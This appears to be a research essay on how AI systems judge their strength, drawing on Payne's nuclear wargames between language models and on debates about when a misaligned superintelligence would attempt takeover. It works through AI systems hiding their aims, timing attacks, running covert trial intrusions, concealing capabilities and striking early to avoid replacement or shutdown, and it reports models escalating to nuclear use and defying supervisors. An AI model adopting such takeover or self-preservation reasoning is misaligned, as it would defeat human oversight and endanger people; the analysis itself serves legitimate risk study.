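In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor at King's College London, had newer models predict each other as they played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

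Both sides moved at the same time. Before each move, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions, but the simulation gave each action a number. Returning to the starting positions was 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and an attack on the opponent's capital and population centres 1,000. The difference between the predicted number and the actual one shows how wrong a forecast was:

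| Model | Average miss, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Average lean | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 6 too high | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 43 too low | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 55 too high | 79% |

The uneven scale makes these figures look better than they are. Every step of conventional conflict lies between 3 and 100, so a model that predicted a diplomatic protest when the opponent raided the border would still be within 50 points. The figures also lack a simple baseline for comparison, such as assuming that the opponent will repeat its last move.

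Payne's percentages and sample sizes imply that about 9% of all forecasts were at least 200 points too low. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so if errors this large were independent, a player would have about a three in four chance of making at least one in a game.

In 46 cases, the simulation imitated an accident by raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. Payne's notes describe some of these raised moves as the model's own choice, so the forecast errors may include accidents that no forecaster could have predicted.

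### Known strength and unknown resolve

Payne's players had little opportunity to misjudge military strength, because every turn the simulation showed each side its share of the two countries' conventional and nuclear power. But the side that escalated further gained ground, and a lead of five points won the game. A player's chance of winning therefore depended on how far its opponent was willing to go, and a player that underestimated its opponent's resolve would overestimate its own chances.

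GPT-5.2 made this mistake most often. In games without a deadline, it kept expecting restraint from opponents that then escalated, and it lost all four games against other models. Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, which GPT-5.2 attributed to poor self-control, but Claude's private notes show that this was deliberate. GPT-5.2's optimism made it passive, whereas the most optimistic players in the human wargame over diamonds attacked more often.

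Claude's forecasts were the most accurate and had almost no bias in either direction, but it reached the level of nuclear use in more games than the other models did. In a game against itself, one side wrote that the two were in an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched several nuclear strikes, explaining that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. The game ended in seven turns, although each side had mostly rated the other's statements as credible. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude mostly seems to have escalated with an understanding of the danger, so its escalation is not evidence of mutual optimism. Three models are too few to show whether better forecasters are generally more aggressive.

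Payne does not report how often a player escalated because of a wrong forecast. The closest figure is for threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of 285 such threats. If the players expected the opponent to back down, they misjudged its resolve about three times in four. But they may have had other reasons for making the threats, such as wanting to look firm in later turns.

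### What a deadline changed

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The median of the highest level GPT-5.2 reached in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, and it won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint and kept expecting it. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still predicted only a nuclear test or demonstration, worth 250 points. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities, worth 850 points, and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. Both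 losing players underestimated GPT-5.2's resolve.

GPT-5.2 seems to have judged its own position correctly. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and about to lose everything. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then carried out a limited strike and won. One side in such games was overconfident and the other was desperate, but their estimated chances of winning could still add up to more than 1, as with Russia and Ukraine.

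Humans could misread an AI in the same way. If an AI had held back for years because it had plenty of time, people might conclude that it was docile. A plan to shut it down or replace it on a fixed date would then remove its reason to wait.

Payne's games don't prove that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different stories, some of which warned of annihilation or the fall of the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. Two other results support the deadline's role. GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs of one of these stories without an enforced deadline. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers 320 games played by four models, and war broke out in every game where the players knew when it would end. Letting the players communicate made war less common.

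### How much came from the rules

The press focused on nuclear weapons, as in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). In 20 of Payne's 21 games, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use. Full nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those the model had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. The blog post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* uses this to show how misleading an accurate headline about the study can be.

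Eight of the 30 possible actions were concessions, and no model chose one. Payne calls this remarkable and somewhat alarming. But conceding would usually have moved a player closer to defeat, because the side lower on the scale lost ground.

The rules also left little room for a deal, because fighting carried almost no penalty. It wore down both armies, but the side with more territory almost always won, and civilian deaths did not affect the result. In the contest over minerals there was no room for a deal, because whoever held more land at the deadline got everything. The prompts also encouraged fighting. In one, the players read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

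A model may also behave differently if it treats the crisis as a game. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, though the countries were named after colours. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 explained one of its most violent moves by saying it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". A national leader would be unlikely to describe a war that way, which suggests that GPT-5.2 was trying to win a game and that its choice may be a poor guide to what it would do outside one.

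Other wargames have turned out less violent. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes one in which AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. League and Dawson expected escalation because of the work of Payne and of Rivera and colleagues, but the players avoided war for several turns. The researchers then raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English, and other researchers have found that models express different values in different languages.

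The escalation seen in 2024 also appeared in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 of them. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

The opponents in Payne's games were other language models, each deciding alone for a whole country. They had no generals who might disobey, no allies to consult and no population that might resist or give up. Russia's mistake about Ukraine was largely a misjudgment of such things. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the models did respond to China's aims, and the traits that made no difference were those of the team a model was simulating. The study therefore does not show, as Payne says it does, that models cannot take account of differences between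 opponents. None of these three studies tested how well a model would judge a human government that reacts to its moves.

### The hope that machines would miscalculate less

Some writers expect AI to reduce the number of wars that begin by mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the argument that an AI as capable as the best humans might be less affected by the emotions and limits of thought that distort leaders' decisions, so misperception would cause fewer conflicts. It cites the political scientist Sarah Kreps, the philosopher William MacAskill with Fin Moorhouse, and a 2016 article by Payne and Kareem Ayoub, among others. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) similarly claims that AI models can generate ideas "without human bias or emotion", but it lists interpreting an adversary's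 intentions among the tasks that require human insight.

Rendall and colleagues also report several objections. Payne argued in 2018 that an AI programmed to assume its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear weapons, warns that systems trained on human data will pick up human biases. Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that rival governments would agree on how AI changes the balance of power, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles.

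Rivera and colleagues note that in older wargames, computer programs that replaced some of the human players escalated more than people did. One proposed explanation is that the programs ignored non-material reasons to avoid war, such as the moral weight of killing. If so, a player could forecast perfectly and still be dangerous, because it would expect to lose little by fighting.

Payne's results count against the stronger versions of the hope. GPT-5.2 kept expecting restraint despite repeated evidence against it, which looks much like wishful thinking, whatever the cause. The models also handled accidents badly. When the simulation escalated a player's action, only that player knew it was an accident. The player was prompted to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Opponents treated the accidents as signs of aggressive character, an error people often make. The affected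 player could have prevented it with one honest message, if the opponent had believed it.

A simpler experiment, *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), measured mutual optimism directly. Ten models stated their chance of winning a debate before seeing any of the opponent's arguments. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to 100%, but models typically put their own chance far above 50%. The overconfidence was statistically significant in 30 of the 40 combinations of model and experimental set-up. Larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, were not clearly better at judging their chances. On average the models were about as overconfident as people, but people adjusted their estimates more to the circumstances.

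In a conflict, estimates like these would leave less room for a deal. But a debater loses nothing by being overconfident, and a model facing real losses might be more careful.

None of this shows that leaders would do better than machines. No people played Payne's games. Claude's forecasts had almost no bias on average, and Blainey would not have said that of most governments on the eve of war. The hope also concerns systems far more capable than these, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

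Training could improve these forecasts, but training a model to win may not be enough. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models that had learned to play a repeated game better against an opponent. On recorded matches, the average squared error of their predictions about the opponent fell from 0.168 to 0.131, still worse than the 0.052 they would have scored by always giving the same probability. When the researchers instead trained models to predict the opponent and gave them a description of its behavior, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess on those matches. That method requires an accurate description of the opponent's behavior, which an AI planning to fight human governments would lack.

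## Whether a much smarter AI would know if it could win

A much smarter AI, one that clearly exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all thinking tasks, might not share the weaknesses of the models in those experiments. People who write about AI risk have debated this mainly as a question about warning shots. If some AIs would overrate themselves, the first takeover attempt might fail and leave people time to act. Humans would never get that kind of warning if every AI too weak to take over realised it.

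### The case that it would wait

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked for events that would make governments and AI researchers much more worried about human extinction. To count, an event had to change the minds of more than half of those who had dismissed the risk. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea before people stop it.

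Kokotajlo doubted that anything like this would happen. He thought there was a very narrow range of ability in which an AI could do frightening damage but still fail at a takeover. An AI in that range would probably know this, and would wait until it was stronger.

The argument does not require a sudden jump in ability, because AIs whose abilities grow gradually might still learn to hide their aims and judge their chances before they become strong enough to take over. The first attempt would then come from an AI that was likely to succeed. A participant in another online discussion compared such AIs to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side. The comparison is better evidence that plotters can hide their aims than that they judge the moment correctly, because some mutinies fail.

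Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the case for halting the development of superintelligence, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, states that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." In their view, an AI capable of killing everyone does not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last second. Any clear disaster would therefore come from a much dumber AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

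Yudkowsky also has a general reason to expect that a much smarter AI would not misjudge its strength in any way we could predict. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an efficient agent as one that never makes an error you can systematically predict. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if we could tell that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate itself. The article compares this to share prices, which are sometimes badly wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict which ones will rise or fall by 10% over the next month.

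One reason to doubt that a much smarter AI will underrate human resistance is that if we can see that attackers tend to make this mistake, the AI can see it too and correct for it. It has presumably read about the invasion of Ukraine and the Bay of Pigs, where the attackers underrated the resistance they would face.

An efficient AI can still be wrong, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the error. Efficiency is also an assumption about how capable the AI is, and one commenter on the article objected that most discussions concern systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, not in every way. An AI might be far better than people at finding weaknesses in software, and so dangerous, but no better at judging crowds. Another commenter offered a short proof that any superintelligence must be efficient, but the proof assumes that a superintelligence predicts its own remaining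 errors better than humans can, which is close to the point in dispute. The recent models tested on self-prediction were all overconfident, and the more capable ones were not generally better.

### Rash systems and foolish wars

The simplest reply is that people start foolish wars, so AIs might too. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post made a version of this argument by asking whether the narrow range existed for humans. The commenter thought it might exist if the frightening event had to be seizing a country, but not if killing a lot of people was enough, and expected many AIs to steal, threaten and then cover up what they had done.

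Events since then favour the commenter on this point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were strong enough to alarm their own developer but nowhere near strong enough to take over the world, so an AI can fall between those two levels. They also didn't wait until they were stronger to attack. But they were trying to learn about a scoring program and had no reason to compare their strength with humanity's, so their attack is poor evidence about how an AI would time a takeover attempt.

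The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that failed attacks are likely even if most hostile AIs judge their chances well. If many AIs are plotting, the first to attack is the one that most underestimates how much preparation it needs.

In titotal's simulation, a thousand AIs each estimate how many years of preparation would give them an 80% chance of victory. Their estimates average ten years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, it typically comes after about 7.5 years, and the first attacker has almost never prepared long enough. With three AIs, all of them wait the full ten years one time in eight.

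titotal also simulated AIs that developers release one after another over five years. The preparation needed falls from ten years to one as the AIs improve, and their estimates become more accurate. The first attack still comes early, after 1.7 years in the median run, from an early AI that is 7.6 years too optimistic. The result depends on the numbers, though. When titotal spread the releases over fifty years and started the preparation time at a hundred years, the early AIs were still plotting when accurate and much stronger ones arrived, and the first attack was no longer premature.

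titotal acknowledges that the reasoning fails if an AI can improve from harmless to unstoppable very quickly, because there would be no period in which weak AIs could attack. Jakub Kraus criticises Yudkowsky and Soares on a related point. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book for Lawfare, they do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that nobody could stop. Without a clean break, there would be systems with a real but uncertain chance of winning, and those are the systems that could misjudge it.

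The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly talking about different AIs. A human-level AI could start a foolish war, as people do, and a later AI could still wait until it cannot lose. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the first possibility, and titotal allows for the second. They disagree mainly about how likely the foolish war is to come first, and about whether people would learn enough from it.

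### Ten AIs with imperfect estimates

An invented example shows how much the risk of an attack depends on the size of the AIs' errors and the number of AIs. Suppose each AI has the same true chance of winning and attacks if it estimates that chance to be above 0.8. Each estimate equals the true chance plus a random error, drawn independently from a bell curve.

| True chance of winning | Standard deviation of the error | One AI attacks | At least one of ten attacks | Some AI attacks, and the first attack fails |
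|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 2% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 21% | 91% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2% | 21% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% | nearly 100% | 1% |

When the true chance of winning is 0.6 and the errors are large, a single AI would usually hold back, but an attack by at least one of the ten is almost certain. Cutting the standard deviation of the error to 0.1 makes an attack unlikely. When the true chance is 0.99, an error may delay an attack but hardly ever leads to the AI's defeat, so poor judgment no longer protects humans. Yudkowsky and Soares have this level in mind.

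The figures for ten AIs assume that their errors are unrelated. If all ten were copies of one model and made the same error, they would all attack or all wait, and the chance of an attack would be 21% instead of 91%. For systems from different companies, the chance is probably in between, since they learn from much of the same material. titotal points out that one attack might set off others, because the remaining AIs would expect humans to tighten their security.

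An efficient AI would correct its first estimate of its chance of winning. Suppose it knew that the true chances of AIs like itself average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that its own errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. It should then move its estimate about three quarters of the way towards 0.6. Even if it had at first been certain of victory, its corrected estimate would be about 0.71, so it would not attack.

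These numbers illustrate Yudkowsky's point. People can see that the AIs that attack are mostly the ones that overrated themselves, and an efficient AI could see it too and hold back. But it can correct for this only if it knows how large its errors are. If it believed their standard deviation was 0.1 when it was really 0.25, it would attack whenever its first estimate exceeded 0.89. One such AI would attack about 12% of the time, and at least one of ten would attack about 73% of the time. An AI would normally learn the size of its errors from a record of similar forecasts, but there is no record of takeover attempts.

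Good calibration would not prevent every failed attack. A perfectly calibrated AI that attacked as soon as its chance of winning reached 0.8 would lose about one attack in five. Failed attacks would be very rare only if the AI were both well calibrated and willing to wait until it was nearly certain of winning.

People can also infer less from peace if such AIs are patient. Suppose humans think a powerful AI is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. If there is a 90% chance that a hostile AI would have attacked by now, the lack of an attack lowers the probability that this one is hostile from 50% to 9%. If that chance is only 20%, the probability falls to 44%.

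### What it could learn and what it could not

A much smarter AI would have large advantages over any general. It could read nearly everything people have published about how societies behave under stress, and perhaps much that they have not. It could study epidemics, power cuts and wars as partial rehearsals. Thousands of copies could search for flaws in a plan, a job the Russian planners of 2022 gave to nobody, and the AI could run simulations to see how the parts of the plan fit together.

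Much of what the AI needed to know would still be hard to get. Some of it is tacit and may never have been written down, such as an engineer's knack for restarting a power station by hand. Governments keep some emergency plans on paper or in a few people's heads. How people would respond to an attack is hard to predict for the same reasons the revolutions of 1989 were. Copies and simulations would help less here, because they add no new facts.

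In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023), a political scientist who studies military technology, argues that war is generally poorly suited to machine prediction. He attributes AI's success in business to companies' plentiful data, clear goals and stable rules. Wars are rare and unlike one another, and opponents bluff and adapt. Machine learning works best when what it is learning does not change quickly, but even on the static fronts of the First World War, each side kept responding to the other's new weapons and tactics.

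Lindsay wrote about the AI of 2023 and considered general AI science fiction, so his conclusions about what machines can do are dated. AI systems now forecast elections and prices about as well as the best humans. His description of the problem has held up better, because a smarter AI would still face opponents who change their behaviour.

He also recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned automatic shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas thought nobody could write software for it that would work reliably the first time. The software would have to recognise weapons and decoys whose properties the enemy could change on the day of an attack, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Programmers had made other military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but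 a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for repairs.

A takeover plan has most of the same problems. An AI could correct its plan during the fighting, which Parnas's software could not do, but it could not rehearse the whole plan without giving itself away. It could run small trials, such as an intrusion that it could pass off as the work of criminals. Suppose each trial gave it as much information about its chances as its first estimate did, and carried a 10% risk of exposure. Five trials would reduce the standard deviation of its error from 0.25 to about 0.1, but there would be a 41% chance that humans had caught it.

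Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar argument for why humans will fail to make a superintelligence safe. According to Kraus, they compare safety methods tested only on weaker AIs to a spacecraft tested only on Earth and then sent to Mars. If it is hard to get something right on the only real attempt, it is also hard for an AI attempting a takeover. The two cases differ somewhat, because the AI could choose its moment and would be the better planner.

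Their best answer is that a much smarter AI would build such large margins into its technology that any remaining uncertainty would not matter. It might not need to know how long people would hold out if it could disable or kill them before they could organise resistance. Russia's planners also thought that speed would make other people's reactions irrelevant. They were wrong about what their army could do, but a much smarter AI might not misjudge its own abilities.

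Such a plan requires the AI to predict how machines or germs will behave instead of how people will, and those predictions are usually easier to test. But testing requires laboratories and materials, and humans could notice the AI acquiring them. Kraus thinks that the weapons might still be hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than humans, and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would block several steps in the book's story of a takeover. The AI would have to estimate how good that security was.

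### What Britain expected from bombing

In the 1930s British officials had to predict the effects of a long campaign by modern bombers against large cities, which had never happened before. They took the casualties per ton of bombs from a small number of German raids in the First World War and multiplied by the tonnage they expected. In 1937 planners thought an attack lasting 60 days could kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The following year, psychiatrists advising the government expected three to four million cases of panic and nervous illness within six months.

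German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain during the Blitz, from September 1940 to May 1941, and about 60,000 during the whole war. The planners' figure implied 10,000 deaths a day, but the average during the Blitz was about 175. The expected wave of psychiatric patients did not come either. Officials had also feared that people who sheltered in London's Underground stations would refuse to come out. Londoners sheltered there anyway, and most went to work in the morning.

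The planners overestimated how much the bombers could deliver and how many people each bomb would hurt. These are physical quantities, so better data could have corrected the estimates. The psychiatrists were guessing how millions of people would behave in conditions none of them had experienced, and no data could have settled that beforehand. A better reasoner with the same evidence could not have known that Londoners would cope, but it could have noticed that the psychiatrists' forecast rested on very little evidence and given a wide range instead of an alarming number.

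British leaders made the same mistake even after their own population had held out under German bombing. In February 1942, they ordered the air force to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. They may have thought heavier raids would succeed where Germany's had failed, but German morale did not collapse either.

Underestimating how much people can bear makes a likely victim more cautious, but it makes an attacker more confident of winning. In 1938, this mistake added to British leaders' fear of bombing, which was one reason they were reluctant to go to war over Czechoslovakia. An AI that learned about human fragility from predictions of disasters, including a great deal of fiction, could pick up an error that had made the writers cautious and become more willing to attack because of it.

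### Knowing gambles

A failed takeover attempt would not prove that the AI had misjudged its chances. Kokotajlo thought the most plausible warning shot was an attempt by an AI that had little to gain from waiting and knew its chance of success was only 1%. He gave something like this a probability of about 5%. titotal describes an extreme case in which an AI values victory so highly that it would attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

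Whether waiting makes sense depends on what might happen in the meantime. Suppose an AI cares only about taking control, has a 0.6 chance of winning now and would have a 0.95 chance in a year. If there is a 10% risk that humans will discover or replace it before then, waiting gives it a 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 chance, so it waits. If the risk is 50%, waiting gives it only a 0.475 chance, so it attacks now. It has made no mistake in either case. Yudkowsky has allowed that a young AI might escape onto the internet early if it expected its developers to erase it and replace it with something it could not bargain with.

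This matters because developers regularly replace their models. An AI that expected its successor to have different goals would be in the same position as GPT-5.2 in Payne's wargames, which used nuclear weapons on the last turn because it was about to lose everything. By titotal's reasoning, the weakest systems are the most likely to be replaced and so would be the most desperate, which means the first attack would again come from an AI with a poor chance of winning.

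Better information about human resilience would stop an AI that had overrated its chances, but not one that was knowingly gambling on bad odds. In the bargaining model, both sides could agree that the gambling AI's chance of winning was 0.05. It would attack because humans had offered it nothing, or because it did not trust their offer. Anything it valued at more than 0.05 of the stake, such as a promise to keep it running after its replacement, would prevent the attack if it believed the promise.

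After a failed attack, investigators might find it hard to tell a misjudgment from a desperate gamble, since both would look like an AI attacking when it was too weak. Records of the AI's reasoning before the attack would help, if humans had kept them and could trust them. Without them, people might mistake a desperate gamble for a misjudgment and expect smarter systems to be safer.

### Showing strength, hiding it or waiting

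An AI that judged its strength correctly would still have to decide how to deal with humans who underrated it. Suppose its true chance of winning is 0.7, humans estimate it at 0.3, and the losses from conflict are again 0.1 for the AI and 0.2 for humans. The AI wants at least 0.6 of the stake, but humans will concede at most 0.5.

A much smarter AI could show humans what it can do, but they could then fix the weakness it had exploited. States face the same problem with weapons that depend on secrecy, as Lindsay (2024) describes in *The More Dismal Science*, a paper on military automation. He concludes that if AI makes forces stronger without making their strength easier to see, miscalculation becomes more likely.

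Suppose the AI demonstrates an intrusion, humans repair the weakness, and both sides then agree on the AI's new, lower chance of winning. If that chance is 0.65, any share for the AI between 0.55 and 0.85 suits both sides. Splitting the difference gives it 0.7, which is better than the 0.6 it could expect from attacking without warning. If the repair lowers its chance to 0.4, splitting the difference gives it only 0.45, and it would do better to attack without warning. It breaks even at 0.55, which is 0.15 below its original chance. That drop is half of what the two sides together would lose by fighting, so the AI can reveal more of its strength when both sides have more to lose.

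An AI that knew of many weaknesses could reveal one and keep the rest secret. Humans would then have reason to suspect that there were others, but they could not be sure. Lindsay also notes that a side that fights with machines cannot prove how much it is willing to suffer if it risks nothing. An AI with backup copies in safe places might have the same problem if it sent a few of them to make a threat.

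Demonstrations also depend on humans responding by bargaining. If humans would instead halt any AI that proved strong, as in Mohseni's model, the AI has a reason to hide its strength, and the disagreement that rules out a deal continues. The AI could then attack by surprise or accept the little humans offered while it grew stronger.

Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, expects a patient AI to choose the last of these. Since it does not age, it could spend decades making people dependent on it for energy, finance, health care and government decisions. He argues that people would have little ability left to resist by the time it acted openly. Such an AI would hardly need to estimate human resilience, because it would have spent years reducing that resilience.

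titotal replies that no AI can wait indefinitely. A rival AI with other goals might appear, humans might discover the plan, or voters might demand a ban. Waiting also requires the AI to predict politics and technology decades ahead, where forecasts by humans and machines are both at their weakest. The two arguments apply to different situations. An AI that nobody can replace, and that has no serious rivals, can afford Yampolskiy's patience, while one of several competing models that its developer updates every few months probably cannot.
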